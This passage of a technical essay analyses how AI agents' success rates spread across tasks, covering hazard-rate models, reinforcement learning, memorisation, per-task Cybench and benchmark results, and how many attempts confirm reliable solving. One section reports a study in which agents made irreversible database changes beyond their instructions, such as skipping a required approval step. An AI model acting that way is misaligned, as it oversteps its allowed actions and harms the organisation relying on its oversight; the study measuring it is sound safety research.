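An unfamiliar setting can have much the same effect as a missing file. Kwa and colleagues gave three models six small jobs from one of METR's own code repositories. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took the code's maintainers less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues observed that the models had the relevant knowledge of tools and techniques but seemed to handle the wider context of a real codebase poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 24% across the six jobs. It got full marks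 on all five attempts at one job and scored zero on four others.

Other obstacles only reduce the chance of success. METR reports that the OSWorld team traced 75% of failures on its test of everyday computer use to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor aim affects every attempt, but the model may sometimes hit the right button. A website that blocks half of all visits at random halves the chance of success. METR tries to remove obstacles that come from the test itself by repairing broken tasks and checking that the model had a large enough token budget.

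Obstacles can only add failures. They help to explain why an average is low, but not why a model solves one task every time.

### Chains of steps

Long tasks give a model many chances to fail. If a task has $n$ necessary steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability $q$, it completes the task with probability $q^n$.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
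| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% |

Long tasks can have very different success rates even when their steps differ only slightly in reliability. A five-step task has a success rate between 10% and 90% if each step's reliability is anywhere from 63% to 98%. For a 50-step task, step reliability has to be between 95.5% and 99.8% to keep the success rate in that range.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard rate, and it works like radioactive decay:

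$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The time horizon $h$ becomes a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. The formula also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise in the data.

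In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton with an analysis that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the timescale, and $k$ determines whether the hazard rate rises or falls as the task goes on. The rate is constant when $k=1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, so the risk of failure per minute falls over the course of a task. The estimate for humans was about 0.37. The choice of curve considerably changes the estimate of how long a task an agent can do reliably.

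| Curve, for an agent with a one-hour horizon | Task length at 90% success | Task length at 10% success | Ratio of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 9 minutes | 3.3 hours | 22 |
| Weibull, $k=0.6$ | 2.6 minutes | 7.4 hours | 171 |
| METR's logistic curve, $\beta=0.6$ | 4.7 minutes | 12.7 hours | 160 |

The hazard rate across a suite can decline even if the hazard rate within each task is constant. In the original essay, Ord pointed out that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Agents would fail most of the risky tasks early, so the success rate across the suite would fall more slowly at longer lengths.

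*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, suggests that the hardest step matters more than the number of steps. In its toy model, the task gets $n_T$ random numbers, in proportion to its length, and the AI model gets $n_M$, in proportion to its ability. The AI model succeeds if it has the highest number, which happens with probability $n_M/(n_M+n_T)$. This probability is a logistic curve in the base-2 logarithm of task length, with a slope of 0.69. The slopes fitted to METR's data for 14 AI models range from 0.49 to 0.78.

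The toy model describes a single attempt, but we can extend it to repeated attempts in two ways. If both sides draw new numbers each time, all tasks of a given length have the same success probability. If both keep their first numbers, the AI model solves each task either always or never. The curve of success against length is identical in the two cases, so we can't use it to determine whether success probabilities on individual tasks lie near zero and one. Real tasks are probably in between, since a task's hardest step stays the same while the AI model's approach to it varies.

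The formula $q^n$ also assumes that one mistake ends the attempt, but models can recover from mistakes, and newer ones do so more often. Kwa and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating failed actions in 12 of its 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. An agent that can test its work and try again may complete a long task reliably even if many of its steps go wrong the first time.

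### Reinforcement learning

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every attempt fails, the reward has no effect on the update, because the scores are all the same. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

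This favours problems with middling success rates. With eight attempts per group, a problem that the model solves half the time has both passes and failures in 99% of groups. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, only 8% of groups are mixed. Training can quickly raise the success rate on the first problem towards 100%, but it does little for the second.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. It includes a histogram of Qwen2.5-7B's success rates on the problems in Minerva, a maths benchmark. After training, more problems had rates near 100%, fewer had rates around 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of exactly zero. In a separate experiment, the same model was trained with GRPO on competition maths problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested on 821 others from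 it.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Mean success rate on problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 15% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 37% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 41% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 44% |

The last column is pass@1 divided by pass@256. Training nearly tripled the average success rate while slightly reducing the number of problems the model could solve at all. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

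Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without teaching them to solve new problems. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, objected that many maths problems have numerical answers that a model can eventually guess. One of their test sets had only 30 possible answers, and an untrained model got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Some of the problems that a model can no longer solve after training may therefore be ones it had only guessed. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also read the original model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school maths problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

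Dragoi and colleagues preferred to count the problems a model solves in at least a given share of attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five algorithms and tested it on five kinds of problem from the OMEGA maths benchmark, using versions that differed from the training problems.

| Training algorithm | Average success rate | Problems solved at least 80% of the time | Problems solved 20–80% of the time | Problems solved less than 20% of the time |
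|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 1.1% | 13.8% | 85.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 77.3% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 15.4% | 4.9% | 79.7% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 13.7% | 9.0% | 77.3% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 23.3% | 10.2% | 66.4% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.0% | 11.9% | 9.0% | 79.1% |

Before training, the model averaged 8% and solved hardly any problems consistently. After training with GSPO, it averaged only 18%, but at least two-thirds of that average came from problems it solved at least 80% of the time. The trained model's average is therefore much stronger evidence of reliable ability than the untrained model's. Training didn't reduce the share of problems with intermediate success rates in every test. On a set of calculus problems, the share solved 20–80% of the time fell from 16% to 4% with PPO but rose slightly, to 17%, with GRPO.

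In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) finds that most of the lost problems had an original success probability between about 0.2% and 10%. In Zhou's simplified account, the model converges on one kind of answer for each problem. If correct answers were common enough at the start, the success probability goes to one, and otherwise it goes to zero. Zhou doesn't claim that GRPO always behaves like this. Zhou proposes that the losses occur because training on other problems changes the whole model and can wipe out a rare correct approach before training has reinforced it. To test this, Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems it had failed in all eight preliminary attempts. Both pass@1 and success over many attempts were higher than with ordinary GRPO.

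Training can also expand what a model can solve. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave their models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, then continued with ordinary GRPO. Each model had needed a little more than 32 attempts on average to solve ten of the problems, and the other ten were just out of its reach at 256 attempts. Across five models, this training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while GRPO without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions provided successes to reinforce on problems where the models would otherwise have had few or none.

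Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models working on short problems. It gives a reason to expect all-or-nothing results from models with similar training, but results on long agent tasks may differ.

### Memorised tasks

A model may solve a very difficult task because its training data contained the answer. It can then succeed on nearly every attempt, even if it would fail every comparable task. Memorisation is therefore a plausible explanation when a model reliably solves one task in a suite where its average score is low.

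The model doesn't need to have seen the exact task. A hacking challenge may use a flaw that someone has explained in a blog post, or differ from a published exercise only in its file names. But a model that remembers the general method and not the details may succeed on only some attempts.

Researchers try to avoid memorisation by using new tasks. Dragoi and colleagues chose benchmarks with problems generated by a computer program, because popular maths problems may have leaked into training data. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues took repository jobs from METR's internal work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on every attempt at one of those jobs, which shows that a model can be reliable on an isolated task without having memorised it.

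A safety assessment should not discard every memorised success, because a memorised attack works on any system that still has the flaw it exploits. Reciting the answer to a maths problem, by contrast, is little evidence that a model can solve others.

### Early divergence between runs

Agents rarely do a task the same way twice. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same agent on the same software issue to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, the median first difference was at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through the run. At temperature zero, the median rose to the 56th token. Every pair that diverged did so within the first 1% of the run.

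Each difference becomes part of the text that the model reads before choosing its next token, so a small change in wording can lead to a different command and then a different plan. The two attempts at the Django issue began to differ in this way, and only one succeeded. When only some plans work, the success probability depends on how often the agent picks one that works, so it can be anywhere between zero and one.

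However, different runs on the same task often reach the same result. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. Its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9% and its pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%, so five attempts would give mixed results on about 37% of the tasks. If every task had a 34.4% success probability, that share would be 87%. Early divergence between runs moves some tasks into the middle range, but large differences between tasks remain.

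Bjarnason and colleagues expect outcomes to vary more in longer runs, because small differences have more time to grow. They didn't measure how variation changes with run length. But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to notice and replace a bad plan, which would make its results more consistent.

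## What repeated runs show about the spread across tasks

Evaluators can measure the spread by running one model several times on every task and counting its successes on each. The results vary a good deal between models and suites. Most models fail some tasks on every attempt, and many solve others on every attempt, but sometimes a model solves most tasks on some attempts and fails them on others.

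### OpenAI's o1 on Cybench

In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published their tests of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The report gives a success rate for every task, so it is still useful even though newer models have long overtaken o1. The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to find a hidden string of text, for example by exploiting a website or breaking a cipher. o1 had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt.

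On the 40 challenges, o1's pass@1 was 34.5% and its pass@10 was 45%, a gain of 10.5 points. If all the challenges had been equally hard for o1, ten attempts would have raised its score to about 98.5%, a gain of 64 points.

The standard error leads to the same conclusion. The institute calculated it across tasks, so the published 7.1 points implies a variance of 0.197. The maximum at that average is 0.226, which makes the ratio $\rho$ 0.87, or 0.86 after correcting for the limited number of attempts.

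The per-task results are consistent with this. o1 never solved 22 of the challenges, and it solved at least 12 others on all ten attempts. It solved one more challenge once and another three times. The success rates on the remaining four must add up to about 1.4 to produce the published average. The ratio is between 0.87 and 0.93, depending on how those successes are divided among the four. The average and its standard error would therefore have been enough to work out that o1's results were close to all-or-nothing.

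In the British institute's results on a handful of tasks involving operating systems, o1 and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a pass@10 of 60%, but o1 was much more reliable. Its pass@1 was also 60%, so it must have solved the same 60% of tasks on every attempt. Claude's pass@1 was 13%.

### Cybench's harder challenges

Most of o1's 34.5% average came from easy challenges. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in the original competition. On the 26 of 40 challenges where that time was 36 minutes or more, o1 averaged between 6% and 10%.

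o1 never solved 21 of the 26. But it solved Permuted, a cryptography challenge that took people 42 minutes, on all ten attempts. The four comparison models (two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o) had ten attempts each and never solved it. The time people needed gave no hint that o1 would find Permuted easy. Another cryptography challenge, noisy-crc, took people 36 minutes, and o1 solved it only once.

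o1 may have been better at the reasoning that Permuted required, or it may have seen a solution in its training data, since Cybench's challenges are public. The success rates can't separate these explanations. The institutes had looked for signs of memorisation in an earlier test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published by NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. Claude did slightly worse on the British institute's private challenges than on public ones, which could reflect memorisation, but there were too few challenges to be sure.

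At least one of the four comparison models came even closer to combining a near-zero average with a reliably solved task. It solved Delulu, a challenge that took people 75 minutes, in nine or ten out of ten attempts. The only other challenge among the 26 that any of the four solved was motp, and none solved it more than six times. The model's average across the 26 was therefore between 3.5% and 6.2%.

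In the earlier NIST report, the same four models also solved only motp and Delulu among the 26 tasks, but none solved motp more than four times in ten or Delulu more than twice. Each averaged at most 2.3% and solved no task reliably. So between the two reports, at least one model went from at most two successes on Delulu to at least nine, while its average over the 26 tasks changed by only a few points. The institutes had adjusted their agent's prompts and added ways to recover from errors because o1 had trouble using tools. Those changes may explain the improvement on Delulu, though the report doesn't discuss it.

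 The 36-minute cut-off is arbitrary. Moving it to 43 minutes would exclude Permuted and lower o1's average to between 2% and 6%.

### Newer repeated runs

A much weaker agent also had many tasks that it either never or always solved. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, eight times on each of 128 issues from public Python projects. The agent never solved 83 of the issues, solved 10 on all eight runs, and solved 35 on some runs but not others. Nguyen puts the success rate of such a small model at about one task in five. If the agent had a 20% chance of solving each task on each run, we would expect about 21 tasks with no successes and none with eight.

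The agent may have been capable of solving some of the 83 unsolved tasks, because a task with a 10% success probability has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. When Nguyen reran the unchanged agent, its average moved by only 1.17 points, since only the 35 tasks with mixed results could change the total. Tasks from the same project tended to succeed or fail together, as they would if they shared an obstacle.

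On SWE-bench Verified, a higher share of tasks had mixed results, about 37% over five attempts for DeepSWE-preview. Devstral-2, a larger model that Bjarnason and colleagues also tested, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so 27% of tasks had mixed results.

The variation between whole runs gives an estimate of $\rho$ for this suite. Ten runs are too few to estimate it precisely for any one set-up, but all twelve set-ups varied less from run to run than they would have if the 500 tasks had been equally hard. On average, the variance between runs was about half what it would have been with equally hard tasks, so $\rho$ was about 0.5, well below o1's 0.86 on Cybench.

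Two models can have the same average success rate on a set of tasks but a different spread. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can write the logic of video games, gave GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 three attempts at each task. Both averaged 34.72%. GLM-5.2 solved 22% of the tasks on all three attempts, compared with 15% for Kimi-K3, but Kimi-K3 solved slightly more tasks at least once. The percentages are consistent with a suite of 72 tasks, and with that count $\rho$ is about 0.61 for GLM-5.2 and 0.47 for Kimi-K3.

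*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) found a similar difference in simulated aircraft emergencies. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each succeeded on about 59% of runs, but Qwen succeeded on all three runs for 51% of tasks, compared with 43% for Gemini. Across the benchmark's 12 models and 73 tasks, 31% of model–task pairs included both successes and failures.

The contrast is larger in *Bank-World* (2026), where four models tried 25 banking tasks eight times each. Grok and OpenAI's Sol each failed five tasks on every attempt, so both had a pass@8 of 80%. But Sol solved eight tasks on every attempt, compared with one for Grok. Gemini failed every task at least once, even though its published pass^2 of 24% implies an average success rate of at least 28%.

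*CWE-bench* (2026) tests whether agents can repair security flaws in software. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 of the 250 tasks on all four attempts and had mixed results on only 44. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a similar average would have meant mixed results on about 200. Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly the same average, but it had mixed results on 66 tasks and solved 16 more tasks than Astra at least once. Astra was also unusually consistent in *ScienceIDE* (2026), which uses scientific software. Over three attempts, it had mixed results on eight of 85 tasks, compared with 29 for Kimi and 33 for Gemini.

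| Suite and model | Tasks | Attempts per task | No successes | Mixed results | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, o1 | 40 | 10 | 55% | 13–15% | 30–33% |
| Python issues, Gemma 4 E4B | 128 | 8 | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| *Bank-World*, Grok | 25 | 8 | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| *Bank-World*, Sol | 25 | 8 | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview | 500 | 5 | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 | 500 | 5 | 24% | 27% | 49% |
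| *CWE-bench*, GPT-6 Astra | 250 | 4 | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 250 | 4 | 21% | 26% | 53% |
| *GameLogicBench*, GLM-5.2 | 72 | 3 | 51% | 26% | 22% |
| *GameLogicBench*, Kimi-K3 | 72 | 3 | 49% | 36% | 15% |

Rows with different numbers of attempts are hard to compare, because extra attempts make mixed results more likely. A model with a 95% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in eight attempts. This makes o1's results more striking, because it had the smallest share of mixed results despite having the most attempts.

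Attempts also need to be made under the same conditions. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max tried about 3,000 scientific computing tasks three times each. It solved 383 once, 326 twice and 129 every time. However, it had 685 successes in the main run and only 737 in the other two combined, a much larger difference than chance would produce. Something probably changed between the runs, so some of the mixed results may not reflect ordinary variation.

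### Why pass@k curves say little about reliable tasks

Many studies publish a curve of pass@k instead of per-task counts. For a single task with success rate $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. Across a whole suite, though, the gap between pass@k and 1 often shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to a negative power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

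The nearly impossible tasks cause this slow decline, as Meir and colleagues also showed. After $k$ attempts, the unsolved tasks are mainly those with a success probability below $1/k$. If the density near zero is $Cp^{b-1}$, their share is

$$\int_0^{1/k} C p^{b-1}\,dp = \frac{C}{b}\,k^{-b}$$

This is a power law with exponent $b$. The full calculation changes the constant but not the exponent:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

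where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions. If pass@k follows this power law, the density near zero must have this form.

Reliably solved tasks hardly affect a power law fitted to hundreds or thousands of attempts, because they are almost always solved within the first few. For example, a task with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has only a one-in-1,000 chance of remaining unsolved after three attempts.

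Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the success rate on each task, and their data provide a counterexample to the o1 case. They used results from Pythia, a family of older open models, on 128 maths problems, and from attempts to make several chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. In most of the distributions, the highest success rate on any single problem or request was around 1% or 10%, so a low average meant that the model had a low success rate on every task.

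Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, as its pass@k rose faster. The attackers eventually got it to comply with every request, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise.

### Low averages without reliable tasks

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent counterexample. The benchmark covers planning problems such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. An agent passes a task if its plan obeys all the rules and meets a set quality standard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried each task three times. The published averages and totals are enough to work out how many tasks it solved once, twice or three times.

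| Difficulty | Tasks | Average | No successes | One | Two | Three | Corrected ratio $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 14 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 23 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.52 |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 23 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

DeepSeek solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one in all three attempts. If every task had the same 13.7% success probability, we would expect about 12 to be solved at least once, with an 8% chance that at least one would be solved all three times. The hard tier is therefore close to a suite in which every task is equally hard for the model, and its low average describes most of the tasks fairly well. DeepSeek may not reliably solve even the task it solved three times, since three attempts are too few to tell.

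The quality standard may partly explain why so many tasks had a single success. When a model's plans are close to the pass mark, small differences between attempts can decide the result. Hacking challenges have no borderline results, because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't.

Three other models, MiniMax-M2.7, MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.5 Plus, each solved one task on the hard tier, for a score of 2.9%. Each might be able to solve that task reliably, but Li and colleagues ran these models only once, so the successes could equally have been luck.

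In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) instead studied whether AI agents cause damage while doing office work. Nine models worked on 20 customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company, for a total of 2,128 runs. Khurdi compared the company's database before and after each run and counted a run as damaging if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its instructions. In one task, for example, the agent was supposed to wait for a board to approve a change.

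No model caused damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. Its damage rate averaged 0.8% across all tasks but was 16% on that one, so a single run of that task would have shown no damage 84% of the time. Across 100 combinations of model and task, Khurdi estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.21, so most of the variation was between runs of the same task.

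Some tasks could still have a 90% probability of damage, because such a task would cause damage in 12 or fewer of 16 runs about 7% of the time. The results also measure how often an agent makes a harmful mistake, rather than what it is able to do. An agent that skips the approval step in 5 of 32 runs could presumably skip it every time if told to. Khurdi's findings are therefore more relevant to accidents than to claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

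### Public run logs

An older test of GPT-5 Pro gives some evidence from a suite with a fairly low average. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six of 48 research-level maths problems in each of two runs and eight different problems overall, so it must have solved four of them both times. If all the problems were equally hard, the expected overlap would have been less than one. One of those four had not been solved by any other model, much as only o1 had solved Permuted. The two runs used different software, so a quirk of one set-up is unlikely to explain the overlap, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability.

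In a small suite, a low average can rule out any reliably solved task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses METR's public logs to give success rates for 37 models on seven machine-learning research tasks. Six of the models averaged between 1% and 5%, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4% and o1-preview at 1.2%. If the tasks are weighted equally, a model with a 90% success rate on one of them would average at least 12.9%, so none of the six reached that rate on any task. However, the averages may pool all the runs instead, since o1-preview's matches one success in 87. In that case, a model could have a high success rate only on a task it attempted very few times.

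The logs needed for a wider search are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page has responses from 104 models to 1,734 items, mostly competition problems. METR has released the raw data behind its time horizons, and according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model ran about eight times on each task. With that many repeats, anyone could select METR's longest tasks, find the models that average below 5% on them, and count how many of these tasks those models solve nearly every time.

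## How to confirm that a task is reliably solved

To confirm that a model reliably solves a task, evaluators need about 30 attempts at it, and they also have to check that the successes are genuine. A few successes in a row can be luck, so a perfect record over a handful of attempts doesn't prove reliability. A handful of attempts per task does give a rough picture of how success probabilities are spread across a suite.

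### What a given number of attempts can reveal

Suppose evaluators draw tasks at random from a large pool and have a model try each one once. The chance of a pass is the pool's average success probability, however much that probability varies between tasks. If success probabilities follow either Beta(2, 98) or Beta(0.002, 0.098), their mean is 2%, but only the second distribution has a peak near one. With one attempt at each of 500 tasks, the number of successes has the same distribution in both cases, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. A second attempt at each task makes them much easier to distinguish, because the model would solve an average of 0.3 tasks twice under Beta(2, 98) and 9.1 under Beta(0.002, 0.098).

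More generally, if a model makes $r$ attempts at a randomly drawn task, the chance of exactly $c$ successes is

$$P(c) = \binom{r}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[p^c(1-p)^{r-c}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pool. Multiplying out the bracket gives powers of $p$ no higher than $p^r$. The results therefore depend only on the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^r$, which are the first $r$ moments of the distribution. The $k$th moment is the same thing as pass^k. As Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, pointed out, $r$ attempts per task give no information beyond those moments, however many tasks there are.

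Two attempts per task are enough to estimate the average and variance of success probabilities across tasks, but two pools can match on both even when only one contains a reliably solved task. For example, suppose that in pool A, the model has a 50% chance of solving each of six tasks in every 150. In pool B, it always solves one task in every 150 and has a 25% chance of solving each of eight others. It never solves the remaining tasks in either pool.

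| Attempts per task | Expected tasks solved every time, per 150 from pool A | Expected tasks solved every time, per 150 from pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong et al., 2019) traces the problem to the psychologist Frederic Lord, who tried in the 1960s to estimate the spread of ability in a population from short tests. The paper shows that choosing the distribution that best explains the success counts is much more accurate than plotting the raw success rates. But many distributions may explain the counts equally well.

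Even the best method can miss a single unusual task. Tian and colleagues measure error as the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. With five attempts per task, every method has an expected error of more than 5 percentage points on at least one distribution. Changing one task in a suite of 50 from never solved to always solved moves the distribution by only 2 points, which is less than that error.

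Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates of the ratio $\rho$ for a whole suite settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on structured tasks, and after 32 or more on complex reasoning.

### Confidence limits for one task

A model with success probability $p$ has a $p^k$ chance of succeeding $k$ times in $k$ attempts. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

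$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

Any lower probability would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time.

| Successes in a row | 95% lower limit | Chance of this record if the true probability is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 97% |
| 5 | 55% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 16 | 83% | 85% |
| 29 | 90% | 75% |
| 59 | 95% | 55% |

o1 solved the Cybench challenge Permuted in all ten attempts, which puts the lower limit on its success probability at only 74%. Nine successes in ten would put it at 61%. To confirm a success probability of at least 90%, evaluators need 29 successes in 29 attempts, 45 in 46, or 59 in 61.

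A task with a true success rate of 95% meets the definition of reliably solved, but the model has only a 23% chance of solving it 29 times in a row. If any of those attempts fails, evaluators haven't confirmed that the task is reliably solved, but they shouldn't conclude that it isn't.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ stays the same. If one attempt leaves a file that helps the next, ten successes may be only slightly stronger evidence of reliability than one.

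### Selecting candidates and retesting them

The lower limit is valid for a task that evaluators chose before seeing any results, but it can be far too high for one they chose because the model kept solving it. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 tasks three times, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt. On average, it will solve 2.7 tasks on all three attempts, and there is a 94% chance that it will do so for at least one. Each of these tasks will have a lower limit of 37%, which is above its true success probability.

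Evaluators could correct for the number of tasks by requiring 73 successes in a row on a task instead of 29, which would keep the overall chance of a false confirmation below 5% across 100 tasks. Using one batch of attempts to pick candidates and a fresh batch to measure them usually takes fewer attempts. The first batch doesn't count towards the final result, so lucky successes in it can't inflate the estimate. Evaluators still need to correct for the number of candidates if several reach the second batch. With four candidates, the requirement rises to 42 successes in a row.

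Nguyen used the same approach to test changes to a coding agent. In initial comparisons, three changes had improved on the original agent by 1.0 to 6.2 percentage points. On new tasks, two did slightly worse than the original and the third did 4.1 points better, but none met the standard Nguyen had fixed in advance. Nguyen used new tasks to test whether the agent had improved in general. To confirm that a particular task is reliably solved, evaluators need new attempts at that same task.

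Testing in two batches can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose 99 tasks in a suite have a 30% success probability and one has a 99% success probability. Evaluators could give every task the same number of attempts, or they could make three attempts at each task and then 29 new attempts at any task solved all three times.

| Plan | Average total attempts | Lower limit after a perfect final record | Chance that the 99% task achieves it | Expected number of 30% tasks that achieve it |
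|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 attempts at every task | 400 | 47% | 96% | 0.8 |
| 29 attempts at every task | 2,900 | 90% | 75% | practically 0 |
| 3 attempts at every task, then 29 at each candidate | 406 | 90% | 73% | practically 0 |

The two-stage plan finds the reliable task almost as often as making 29 attempts at every task does. At the $7.51 per attempt that Zhang and colleagues paid in *ClawBench*, it would cost about $3,000 instead of $21,800.

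Evaluators could do better still by loosening the first stage to at least two successes in three attempts, then dropping each candidate at its first failure in the retest. About 21 of the 30% tasks would qualify by luck, but most would fail on the first or second fresh attempt. The total would fall to about 356 attempts, and the chance of confirming the 99% task would rise to 75%.

Some two-stage methods allocate attempts to make the average success rate more precise, rather than to confirm that individual tasks are reliably solved. The method in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small, equal number of attempts at each task, then concentrates on tasks whose success probability seems close to 50%, because those add most to the uncertainty in the average. Compared with equal attempts throughout, this reduced the variance of the average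 by 12.8% with a budget of eight attempts per task and by 33.6% with 64. But a task that the model solved every time in the first batch gets relatively few further attempts, even though such tasks most need them to confirm that they are reliably solved.

Stopping rules can also miss reliably solved tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends testing once its estimates are precise enough. In nine trial settings, it would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts. The program is more cautious when estimated performance is below 1%, because rare successes matter most there, but a suite with a 2% average would not trigger that safeguard by default. Once the average is precise enough, the program can skip tasks that the model hasn't yet tried, and the model might reliably solve one of them.

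### Pooling tasks in a hierarchical model

Evaluators can also use the results on other tasks to improve the estimate for each one. A hierarchical model treats the success probabilities as draws from a shared distribution, estimates that distribution from the whole suite, and combines it with each task's own results. If the shared distribution is Beta($a$, $b$), a task with $c$ successes in $r$ attempts has an estimated success probability of

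$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+r}$$

This estimate lies between the task's observed rate, $c/r$, and the average of the shared distribution, $a/(a+b)$. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. The pull is stronger when $a+b$ is larger relative to $r$.

Shrinkage is often a good remedy for the selection problem. Tian and colleagues describe many coins, each tossed twice, of which about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and half land once on each side. Fair coins would produce this pattern, while coins with different biases would give more matching pairs. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair, even though its observed rate is 100%. Similarly, if 100 tasks each had a 30% success probability, pooling would correctly lower the estimates for those that succeeded more often by luck.

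It can also pull down the estimate for a task that really is different. In an invented suite of 100 tasks with five attempts each, a model never solves 59 tasks, solves 33 once, seven twice and one all five times, for an average success rate of 10.4%. The single beta distribution that best fits these counts is about Beta(2.2, 19.1), which has one peak, near 6%.

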